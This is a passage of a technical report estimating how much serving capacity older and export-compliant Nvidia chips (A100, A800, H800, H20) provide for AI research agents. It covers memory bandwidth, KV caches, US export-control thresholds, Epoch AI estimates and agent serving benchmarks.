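# How much older and export-compliant AI chips add to an automated AI research workforce

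## The chips, the work and the units of measurement

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The usual type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The American company Nvidia has more than 90 percent of data-center GPU sales, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Since October 2022 the US government has limited which of these chips companies may sell to China, and Nvidia has responded with versions that fall just outside the limits in force at the time. Chinese data centers now contain these export-compliant chips, the A800, H800 and H20, alongside A100s from before the limits. The limits are based on arithmetic speed, and an A100 or an H20 is much slower than a current chip by that measure. But running AI agents also depends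 on other features of the chip, and the older and compliant chips compare much better with current ones on some of these.

One possible use for these chips is automated AI research. An automated AI researcher is an AI agent that writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and chooses what to try next. The agent is built around a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a reply, which may contain a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating these steps until the job is done.

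A copy is one running instance of such an agent. Many copies can share a group of chips, often eight in one server, that holds a single set of model weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model). Each copy has only its own text and some stored results that go with it. The number of copies per server is not fixed, because the same server can run a few copies that write quickly or many that write slowly. A copy waiting for an experiment to finish writes nothing, but its stored results may still take up memory, and the experiment also needs chips.

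### How a language model serves an agent

Inference means running a trained model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two stages, which place very different demands on the chip.

In prefill, the model reads its input. All the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel and use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The limit is therefore usually arithmetic speed. On an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit at inputs of about 256 tokens, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026), and an agent's input is normally far longer.

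In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does only about one operation per byte it reads.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates the break-even point for the NVL version of the H100, below which memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic limits a task's speed. That chip can do 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so the break-even point is about 214 operations per byte. Decode for a single request is far below that, at one operation per byte. On the standard H100, it would use roughly a third of one percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

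Serving many requests together solves this problem. Batch size is the number of requests that a chip or group of chips handles in the same step. With a batch of 50, one pass through the weights yields 50 tokens instead of one, and the operations per byte rise about fiftyfold. By this rough count, the H100 NVL would need a batch of over 200 before its arithmetic speed became the bottleneck.

In practice the KV cache gets in the way. As a model reads a token, it computes a "key" and a "value" in each of its layers, two lists of numbers that every later token has to consult. Storing them saves the model from rereading the earlier text at each step. The store is the KV cache, and its size is easy to work out. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, a token takes up

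2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. An agent that has built up 100,000 tokens of code, logs and notes therefore needs about 33 GB. The weights of the same model take 140 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, so after loading the weights they have room for about fifteen such agents, and fewer once the server sets aside some working space. Nothing about arithmetic speed enters into that calculation.

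The KV cache also weakens the benefit of batching. At each step, the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it must also read a separate cache for each request. Requests that start from the same text can share that part of the cache. With long texts, decode can stay limited by memory bandwidth even at a large batch size.

### The four things a chip supplies

A chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill and most of training, while its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its own memory, limits most of decode. *The 1/W Law* (2026) compares the H100 and H200, which have equal arithmetic speed. For Llama 3.1 70B split over eight chips, it calculates that the part of a decode step that scales with the size of the weights takes 6.72 milliseconds on H100s and 4.76 on H200s. The H200 is therefore 1.41 times as fast on this part, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory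 bandwidths, 1.43.

Memory capacity determines whether a server can hold the model and how many copies' KV caches fit beside it. It also affects decode, because the caches must fit in memory for the server to run a large batch.

The last item is interconnect, the links between chips. When a model is too large for one chip, the chips that share it must swap partial results at every layer, in both prefill and decode. Nvidia's chips do this over a link called NVLink. The time each exchange takes depends only partly on bandwidth. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes a fixed delay of about 6.8 microseconds per exchange, which more bandwidth does not shorten. Many operators also now run prefill on one pool of chips and decode on another, so the KV cache has to travel from the first pool to the second. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists three vendor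 partnerships that adopted this split in 2026, and argues that buyers should now test the link between the pools separately.

Compliant chips fit the same division of labor. *RollArt* (2025), a paper on training agents by trial and error, describes a typical setup in which H800s do the training and H20s generate the agents' output, because decode needs high memory bandwidth.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) | Main number formats for AI |
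|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | FP16, BF16, INT8 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | FP16, BF16, INT8 |
| H100 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | FP16, BF16, INT8, FP8 |
| H800 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | FP16, BF16, INT8, FP8 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | FP16, BF16, INT8, FP8 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | FP16, BF16, INT8, FP8 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 270 | 8.0 | 1,800 | FP16, BF16, FP8, FP6, FP4 |

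A survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), provides the arithmetic and memory figures for the A100, H100 and H200. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) provides the NVLink figures for the same three chips. *RollArt* provides the H800 and H20 rows. For the A800, the slower link figure comes from Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The rest of that row repeats the A100's figures, since Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the two as basically the same chip.

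The figures in the B300 row come from several sources. The research group Epoch AI describes the chip as a mid-cycle refresh of the B200, and by late 2025 the B300 made up most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. Its memory capacity comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and its 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed they report. The link speed is the figure *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) gives for that chip generation. The memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s is the survey's figure for the B200.

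The number in each format's name is its number of bits. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point number, INT8 is an 8-bit integer, and BF16 is a variant of FP16 with a wider range. Halving the bits halves the memory the weights need and usually doubles the arithmetic speed. The A100 and A800 can do 8-bit arithmetic on integers but not on floating-point numbers, and no chip before the B300's generation has hardware for 4-bit floating point.

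Published chip specifications can mislead in two ways. First, Nvidia often lists the speed with sparsity, a technique that skips half the multiplications when at least two in every four weights are zero. This is double the ordinary, or "dense", speed. Nvidia's H200 page, for instance, gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second where the table has 990. Second, one name can cover several products. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) reports experiments on H800s with 756 trillion operations per second and only 2 TB/s of bandwidth. Those numbers match the plug-in card version of the H100, so an inventory that lists "H800s" may not identify exactly which chips are installed. All the figures are also peaks. *Inference economics of language models* assumes that an H100 sustains no more than 75 percent of its rated memory bandwidth.

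In the table, arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory. From the A100 to the B300, 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth fourfold and memory capacity a little over threefold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find the same pattern across Nvidia's data-center chips from 2007 to 2025, with 16-bit speed doubling every 1.43 years and memory size and bandwidth only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Older chips therefore fall behind more slowly in memory than in arithmetic speed.

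### How the compliant chips arose

The H20's odd profile, with less than half the arithmetic of an A100 and more bandwidth than an H100, is a product of the export rules. These come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, and their central quantity is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is the speed on the data sheet. Only the dense speed counts, and if a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest result applies. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers.

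NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying the latter by the bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, which gives 296 × 8 = 2,368. The 16-bit speeds give the same results for both chips. The A100's figure is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The B300's figure, based on its 4-bit speed, is 56,000, nearly 24 times the H20's.

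The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in October 2022. It required a license for sales to China of any chip that scored 4,800 or more on the measure the bureau later renamed TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at a total rate of 600 GB/s or more. The A100, with an NVLink rate of exactly 600 GB/s, and the H100 both met these conditions.

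The rule restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so a chip that failed either one stayed legal. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. The H800 also lost much of its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models. Everything else that matters for running an agent stayed the same. The transfer-rate test expressly excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", which include a chip's own working memory, so memory bandwidth did not count toward the limit.

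A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that chips below the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as those above them. The new rule dropped the transfer-rate test. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that parameter. From then on, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-center chip under control, and that covered both the A800 and the H800.

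The rule also added a measure by the name of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimeters. Its purpose was to stop buyers from assembling the power of one forbidden chip out of many small permitted ones. The thresholds for data-center chips then ran as follows:

- The stricter tier covers a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
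- A lower tier, for which exporters could use an exception after notifying the bureau, covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold. If its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, its density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. It therefore falls outside both tiers, as Nvidia intended. Within weeks of the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) observed in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had placed its new chips right at the limits for both measures. Because the rule had dropped the transfer-rate test and did not test memory, Nvidia had to limit only the chip's arithmetic. The H20 got the H100's full 900 GB/s link, more than twice as fast as the H800's, and more and faster memory than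 the H100. It shipped from February 2024 until a further restriction in April 2025.

### One stock, several sizes

The usual unit for adding up a mixed stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, follows Epoch AI's method and defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. An H800 counts as 1, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. Like TPP, the unit measures only arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this understates the usefulness of the H20, which it considers arguably better than the H100 for inference. Patel and colleagues similarly put one of Nvidia's new China chips more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 in running language models, which is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth.

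The same division can be done with the other columns of the table. A thousand H20s equal 150 H100s by arithmetic speed, but about 1,190 by memory bandwidth and 1,200 by memory capacity. A thousand A100s equal 315 by arithmetic speed, 600 by bandwidth and 1,000 by capacity. For the H20, the choice of unit changes the answer eightfold for the same number of chips. An automated researcher's time is split between reading, writing and waiting, and each depends mainly on a different column, so it isn't obvious which unit best tracks the number of research agents that a stock of chips can run.

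## What the specifications imply for each stage of an agent's work

A chip's arithmetic and its reading of memory can largely happen at the same time, because the chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it is still computing the current layer. The standard model of running time, the roofline model, therefore counts only the slower of the two:

time per step = max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

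### The crossover batch size

Take decode with a "dense" model, in which every token uses every weight. Let N be the number of weights, b the bytes per weight, B the batch size, F the chip's arithmetic speed and W its memory bandwidth. Each request needs 2N operations per token, but the chip reads the weights only once for the whole batch. Leaving KV caches aside for now,

computing time = 2NB ÷ F, and data-moving time = Nb ÷ W.

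The two are equal when B = (b ÷ 2) × (F ÷ W). Below this batch size, memory bandwidth limits decode, and an extra request adds almost no time. Above it, arithmetic speed limits decode, and each extra request slows all the others. N cancels out, so the crossover batch size is the same for small and large dense models. With 16-bit weights, b is 2 and the crossover equals the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth.

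| Chip | 16-bit operations per byte | 8-bit operations per byte | Crossover batch size, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | no 8-bit floating point | 156 |
| H100, H800 | 295 | 591 | 295 |
| H20 | 37 | 74 | 37 |

The Chinese AI company StepFun lists the same ratios in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), with the A800 in place of the A100. Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles the ratio on the H100 and H20 but halves the bytes per weight, so the crossover stays the same. A later H20 has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, and *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) gives its 16-bit ratio as only 31.

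For a dense model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, spread over eight chips, the formulas give these times per decode step at peak speeds:

| Batch size | Eight A100s | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 ms | 5.2 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 32 | 8.8 ms | 5.2 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 128 | 8.8 ms | 5.2 ms | 15.1 ms |
| 512 | 28.7 ms | 9.1 ms | 60.5 ms |

At small batch sizes the H20 is 19 percent faster than the H100 because its bandwidth is 19 percent higher. It falls behind the H100 at a batch size of about 44 and behind the A100 at about 74. At very large batch sizes the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

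Prefill processes many tokens at once, like decode with an enormous batch. To read 100,000 tokens with the same model, eight H100s need at least 1.8 seconds just to multiply by the weights, eight A100s need 5.6 seconds and eight H20s need 11.8 seconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, nearly doubles all three figures at this length. The H20 is the slowest of the three at reading, although it is the fastest at writing for a small batch.

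### Why the model's design moves the crossover

Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which split most of their weights into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. A large batch still touches nearly all the experts, so the chips read almost every weight but do far fewer operations with each. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* accounts for this by dividing the crossover for a dense model by the share of experts that each token uses. For the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, this share is about 9 in 256, which raises the crossover from 37 to about 1,050 on H20s and from 295 to about 8,400 on H800s. These batches are spread across all the chips that share one set of weights, but they are still large, so an H20's weak arithmetic does little harm over a wider range of batch sizes.

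Batching doesn't change the ratio of operations to bytes for KV caches, because each request brings its own cache and adds both in equal proportion. The ratio depends on how the model's attention works. With 8-bit caches, StepFun counts 32 operations per byte for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and 512 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3's figure is below the ratio of every chip in the table, so bandwidth limits its attention on all of them, and the H20 performs best. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed cache and does more arithmetic on it. Its figure is close to the H800's 591 but about seven times the H20's 74, so arithmetic can limit its attention on an H20 even for a single request.

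StepFun turns this into theoretical costs, assuming rents of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. With 8,000 tokens of context, attention for a million output tokens of Qwen3 235B costs $0.135 on H800s and $0.054 on H20s. For DeepSeek-V3, the H800 is cheaper, at $0.054 against $0.128 on H20s. Meng and Pan built a form of attention that can run compressed or expanded with the same weights. In single-chip tests, the compressed form was 5.5 times as fast on an H800 as on the 141 GB H20, while the expanded form was about a third faster on the H20. The H20 is therefore good at decode only for some models.

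### Epoch AI's estimate for the newest chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the runtime model on a much larger scale. It estimates how many output tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. In late 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. The estimate excludes all A100s, H800s and H20s, so it is a baseline to which the output of older chips would be added.

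The model served is Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has a trillion weights, and each token uses 32 billion of them. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights, 8-bit caches, racks of 72 linked chips and at least 35 tokens per second for each user. Every request produces 1,000 tokens of output, from an input of 8,000 tokens for general use and 25,000 or 128,000 for agents.

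For an 8,000-token input on a GB200 rack, prefill and decode together need about 1.5 milliseconds of computing per request. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds for the batch, because the rack reads 500 GB of weights a thousand times over, plus half a millisecond per request for the caches. Operators can overlap the two by feeding pieces of the next batch's prefill into the current batch's decode, a technique called chunked prefill. A full cycle then takes

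max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds,

and the crossover is at a batch of 869. With 25,000 tokens of input it drops to 130, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length.

Epoch AI also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step. It assumes this triples decode speed at a fixed batch size but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill.

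Up to this point the model assumes perfect hardware use. To correct for that, Epoch AI fitted it to 111 runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 in InferenceX, a public collection of inference measurements from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best fit has chips reaching 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The output of a GB200 rack falls from a little over 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000. For all the racks together the results are:

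| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200s and GB300s |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts output by a factor of 40, so the assumed context length affects an estimate of the number of agents more than most uncertainties about the chips do. But the figure in the bottom row is probably too low for a well-run agent. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn, so the rack processes all 128,000 input tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it generates, whereas with an agent the server has usually processed most of the input in earlier requests.

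Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, based on token counts from Google and other providers and reported use by programmers at Meta and Apple. It estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold, though it calls its demand figures highly uncertain. It expects a shortage first in long-context work, which is the kind agents do. The model's calibration also has weak points. Before correction, the model overestimated the InferenceX runs by a factor of five on average, and the largest of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

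The same method works for a single older server. A request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out takes about 576 trillion operations on Kimi K2.6's weights. If we ignore attention, caches and all losses, eight H20s can do this in 0.24 seconds and eight H100s in 0.036 seconds. The server must also read the weights once for each output token. A thousand reads take 15.6 seconds on the H20s and 18.7 on the H100s, but the whole batch shares them. The H20 server is therefore faster up to about 77 simultaneous requests. Its output levels off near 4,100 tokens per second, while the H100 server could in principle reach about 27,500. Prefill limits the H20 here because eight of every nine tokens are input.

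### Does a 1.6-trillion-parameter model fit?

The model has to fit in memory before any of these speeds matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test because it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion, according to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The experts' weights are in a 4-bit format, and most of the KV cache is in 8 bits. NVIDIA's deployment guide for the August version lists the files at about 832 GiB, or 893 GB. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, lists the model at about 960 GB.

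The model fits in a server with eight 141 GB H20s, but not in one with eight A100s or H800s (640 GB in total) or eight standard H20s (768 GB).

The cache is surprisingly small. V4 Pro has 61 layers, and their settings imply two kinds. In 30 of them, the model keeps one entry for every 4 tokens, along with a smaller index entry that helps it choose which entries to read. In the other 31 it keeps one entry for every 128 tokens. An entry has 512 numbers and serves as both key and value, and an index entry has 128. Per token of text, that makes

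30 × (512 + 128) ÷ 4 + 31 × 512 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,900 numbers.

At two bytes per value, a million-token text would take about 10 GB, which agrees with the 9.62 GiB that vLLM's developers calculate. The formats in use halve this to about 5 KB per token, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of history needs about 0.5 GB, compared with 33 GB for Llama 3.1 70B. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, which would need 7 GB for the same history.

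Simple subtraction gives the room left for such agents:

| Chips | Total memory | Left after one set of weights | Caches of 100,000 tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100 or H800 | 640 GB | does not fit | 0 |
| 8 H20 (96 GB) | 768 GB | does not fit | 0 |
| 8 H20 (141 GB) | 1,128 GB | 235 GB | about 480 |
| 16 A100 or H800 | 1,280 GB | 387 GB | about 780 |
| 16 H20 (96 GB) | 1,536 GB | 643 GB | about 1,300 |

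These numbers are far too high. NVIDIA reports that eight H200s, which have the same 141 GB per chip as the larger-memory H20, have room for only about 3.1 million tokens of cache. That is enough for 31 agents with 100,000 tokens each, rather than 480.

Most of the gap probably comes from duplicated weights. vLLM's recommended setup splits the experts across the chips but copies all other weights onto every chip. Each expert in V4 Pro has about 66 million weights, and a token uses seven experts in each of 61 layers, which makes 28 billion weights. The other 21 billion of the 49 billion active weights are on every chip. At one byte per weight, seven extra copies take up nearly 150 GB, and the serving software also needs working space.

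On sixteen chips, the same setup puts roughly 55 GB of experts and 21 GB of other weights on each chip. That leaves about 4 GB free on an 80 GB A100 or H800. Working space would probably use that up, making a third server necessary. A 96 GB H20 has about 20 GB free, so two H20 servers could hold a few hundred agents of this size.

H800s and H20s lack 4-bit arithmetic, but they can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them to 8 before use, which DeepSeek found loses nothing. An A100 has to expand them to 16 bits. vLLM also supports only an 8-bit floating-point cache for this model, and the A100's arithmetic units cannot handle that format directly. The memory figures for A100s therefore also assume that someone has written suitable software. Smaller models avoid much of this trouble. The 284-billion-parameter V4 Flash runs on a single server of eight H100s, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a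 guide for SGLang, another open-source serving program.

### What the links between chips cost

A model that spans several servers depends on the network between them as well as on NVLink within each. DeepSeek ran V3 on H800s in groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). In every layer, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

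Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, calculate the speed limit this sets. Suppose each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and every token goes to nine experts. A token's data consists of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network card that carries 50 GB/s, this takes

3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 billion ≈ 121 microseconds.

DeepSeek alternates two batches so that one computes while the other communicates, and each layer then takes 242 microseconds. The 61 layers together take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. The same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second on a GB200 rack, where all 72 chips share links of 900 GB/s in each direction.

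The network card sets that limit, not the H800's reduced NVLink, so an H100 cluster with the same cards would have the same limit. The reduced NVLink matters when the chips in one server split every layer among themselves, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction on an H100 and 200 on an H800. When the 70-billion-weight model above is split over eight chips, they exchange data twice in each of its 80 layers. With the usual exchange method and a batch of 32, sending the data takes about 0.7 milliseconds per decode step on H800s and 0.3 on H100s, which is small next to a 5-millisecond step. In prefill the chips exchange far more data. For an 8,000-token input, the transfers take about 180 milliseconds on H800s and 80 on H100s, compared with 140 milliseconds of arithmetic on either chip.

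Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism in training for this reason and used it only selectively in inference. They also changed the model so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. During training, the traffic still occupied up to 20 of each H800's processing units, which could otherwise have done arithmetic.

Chips with slower arithmetic need less link bandwidth to stay busy. *DeepSeek-V4* derives a rule for V4 Pro that each GB/s of link bandwidth is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second. At full 8-bit speed, an H800 would need about 320 GB/s, more than its NVLink provides in one direction. An H20 needs about 48 GB/s and an A100 at its 16-bit speed needs about 51, so an ordinary 50 GB/s network card is enough for the H20 and almost enough for the A100. Spreading a large model over several servers therefore wastes less of an H20's arithmetic capacity than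 of an H800's. The rule applies to chips running at full arithmetic speed, and all of them need less bandwidth in decode with small batches.

### What changes when the user is an agent

An agent's context grows with every round of its work. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, cite an average of 20 to 30 rounds per task and say a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens, in some cases over a million. Their main argument is that the roofline model leaves out memory capacity, which can be the limit for such work.

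A workload can be described by two quantities. Operational intensity is the number of operations per byte moved, and the capacity footprint is the memory each request needs for its own KV cache and its share of the weights. When the footprint is large, the memory fills up while the batch is still small. The chip's arithmetic units then sit mostly idle, and buying more chips adds memory without raising the operations per byte.

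For example, when Llama 3.1 70B runs with 100,000 tokens per agent, eight H100s can hold about 15 agents, as the previous section worked out, which is far below the crossover of 295. In each decode step the server reads nearly everything in its memory, which takes about 24 milliseconds. Eight H20s hold 19 agents and also take 24 milliseconds, because their extra bandwidth offsets their extra memory. Eight A100s hold 15 agents and take 40 milliseconds. In total, the H100s generate roughly 640 tokens per second, the H20s 790 and the A100s 380. An H20 has only 0.15 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, but here it generates about 1.25 times as many tokens per second, while an A100 generates about 0.6 times as many.

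This example favors the H20 because it leaves out prefill and uses a 2024 model with a very large cache. Zhao and Liu also rely mainly on a dense Llama model with 70 billion weights, although they show that compressed attention shrinks the footprint considerably. With a cache like V4 Pro's, a server can hold many more agents, so arithmetic speed matters again. Counting only the weights, decode for V4 Pro would reach its crossover at a batch of about 670 on H20s and 5,400 on H800s. Two H20 servers with a few hundred long-context agents would still be short of the H20 crossover, but not by much.

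The amount of prefill work depends on how much text the server can reuse. If it still has the cache of an agent's history, it processes only the latest command and its output. In the Kimi example above, if 7,200 of the 8,000 input tokens are already cached, the arithmetic per request falls to a fifth, and the batch size at which the H20 server's throughput levels off rises from about 64 to 320. Reuse helps the H20 more than it helps a faster chip, because it removes the work that the H20 does worst.

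The saved caches need to be stored while the agents wait for their experiments. DeepSeek writes V4's compressed entries to disk and loads them when the same text appears again. SGLang can move caches to the server's ordinary memory or to an external store. For V4 Pro, reloading 100,000 tokens means moving half a gigabyte, while processing the text again would take sixteen H20s at least two seconds at full speed. Llama's 33 GB caches take much longer to move. Zhao and colleagues warn that such transfers can also compete with the traffic between experts for the same connection.

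Some newer models reduce the prefill work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion weights per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, with a 4-bit main cache. This design suits chips with low arithmetic throughput. It also reduces the need for memory capacity, so the H20's larger memory, one of its two advantages over the H100, matters less.

### Where calculations from specifications go wrong

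The efficiencies Epoch AI found, 65 percent for arithmetic and 30 percent for bandwidth, would by themselves more than double every crossover batch size in this section. It is unknown whether they apply to H20s or A100s. Epoch AI fitted one value for all chips in its sample, and the bandwidth figure also reflects the time chips spend communicating with each other.

Speed estimates for long inputs can be off by much more. For a million-token input to V4 Pro, eight H200s at peak speed would need six to seven seconds for the weight computations and perhaps as long again for attention. NVIDIA says the first token takes minutes to arrive, and recommends such inputs only for work that nobody is waiting on. NVIDIA also left speculative decoding off on these chips because it made V4 Pro much slower, although the technique triples decode speed in Epoch AI's model.

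Software can matter as much as the chip. Meng and Pan predicted from the specifications that, for attention split over eight of the larger H20s, one of their two methods would be 1.8 times as fast as the other. In their test it was 7.8 times as fast, partly because its code was more efficient. DeepSeek says a chip can also reach its power limit and slow down when a program keeps arithmetic, memory and network busy at once, which none of these formulas include.

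## What serving benchmarks measure on older and newer chips

A serving benchmark sends requests to a model on real chips and times the replies, so its results reflect the communication delays, slow software and power limits that calculations from specifications leave out. Two firms began publishing such benchmarks for agents in 2026, SemiAnalysis with AgentX and Artificial Analysis with AA-AgentPerf. Epoch AI instead built an index that estimates how much agent work each chip can do. In all three, the newest chips lead the older ones by much more than their arithmetic speeds suggest.

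The results often refer to Nvidia's chip generations. The A100 and A800 belong to the Ampere generation, the H100, H200, H800 and H20 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. The GB300 is a B300 sold in a rack where NVLink connects 72 chips. The other chips usually come in servers of eight.

### AgentX: replaying recorded sessions

SemiAnalysis recorded its employees' use of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code to get a realistic workload. The collection contains over 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens, which represent more than $3 million of spending (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). The benchmark uses 393 of these sessions.

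The published recordings contain none of the employees' text. SemiAnalysis split each request into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with a code that depends on the block and everything before it. Requests that started with the same text therefore start with the same codes, so a server can reuse its KV cache where it could have with the originals. For the replay, a program fills the blocks with synthetic text.

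The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, a ratio of 320 to 1. Most of the input is text the server has already processed. The agent pauses for a median of 3.84 seconds between requests, mainly to run its tools. In 44 percent of the sessions, the agent also starts subagents, which are short-lived helpers whose fresh context the server has to process from scratch.

SemiAnalysis fills the caches in a warm-up, keeps a fixed number of sessions active for an hour, and then repeats the test with other numbers of sessions. More sessions raise the chips' total output but slow down each agent, so the ratio between two chips' total output depends on the speed per agent chosen for the comparison. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an extreme case from another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. A rack of Nvidia's new Vera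 Rubin chips produced 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests and about 48,900 with 1,536. At the higher load, each user got 32 tokens per second instead of 161.

The August results cover Blackwell chips, the H200 and several AMD chips, and one comparison includes the H100. The Hopper chips' performance depends on the model. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues find that the H200 is competitive with the B200 in performance per dollar when there are few simultaneous sessions, but falls far behind when there are many because it runs out of memory. On Qwen3.5, Alibaba's 397-billion-weight model, the B300 delivers 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. Hopper chips perform worst on Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights don't fit even in a server with eight B200s.

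NVIDIA derives larger ratios from the same benchmark. It reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at up to 10 times lower cost per token, and up to 80 times the throughput per megawatt for Kimi K3. These ratios come from the speeds per agent at which the GB300's lead is greatest, so the gap is usually smaller for an H200 owner who can choose a different speed. In SemiAnalysis's older test, where every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the gap reaches 40 times for DeepSeek-R1.

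At some speeds, we can't calculate a ratio of B300 to H200 throughput. For example, when each user gets 93 tokens per second on the GLM 5.3 model, SemiAnalysis lists about 20,000 tokens per second for each B300 but has no result for the H200.

### AA-AgentPerf: counting agents at a set speed

Artificial Analysis had three open models fix issues in public code repositories and recorded the sessions, which run up to 200 turns. Requests average about 27,000 input tokens and go up to 131,000, so the contexts are much shorter than in AgentX.

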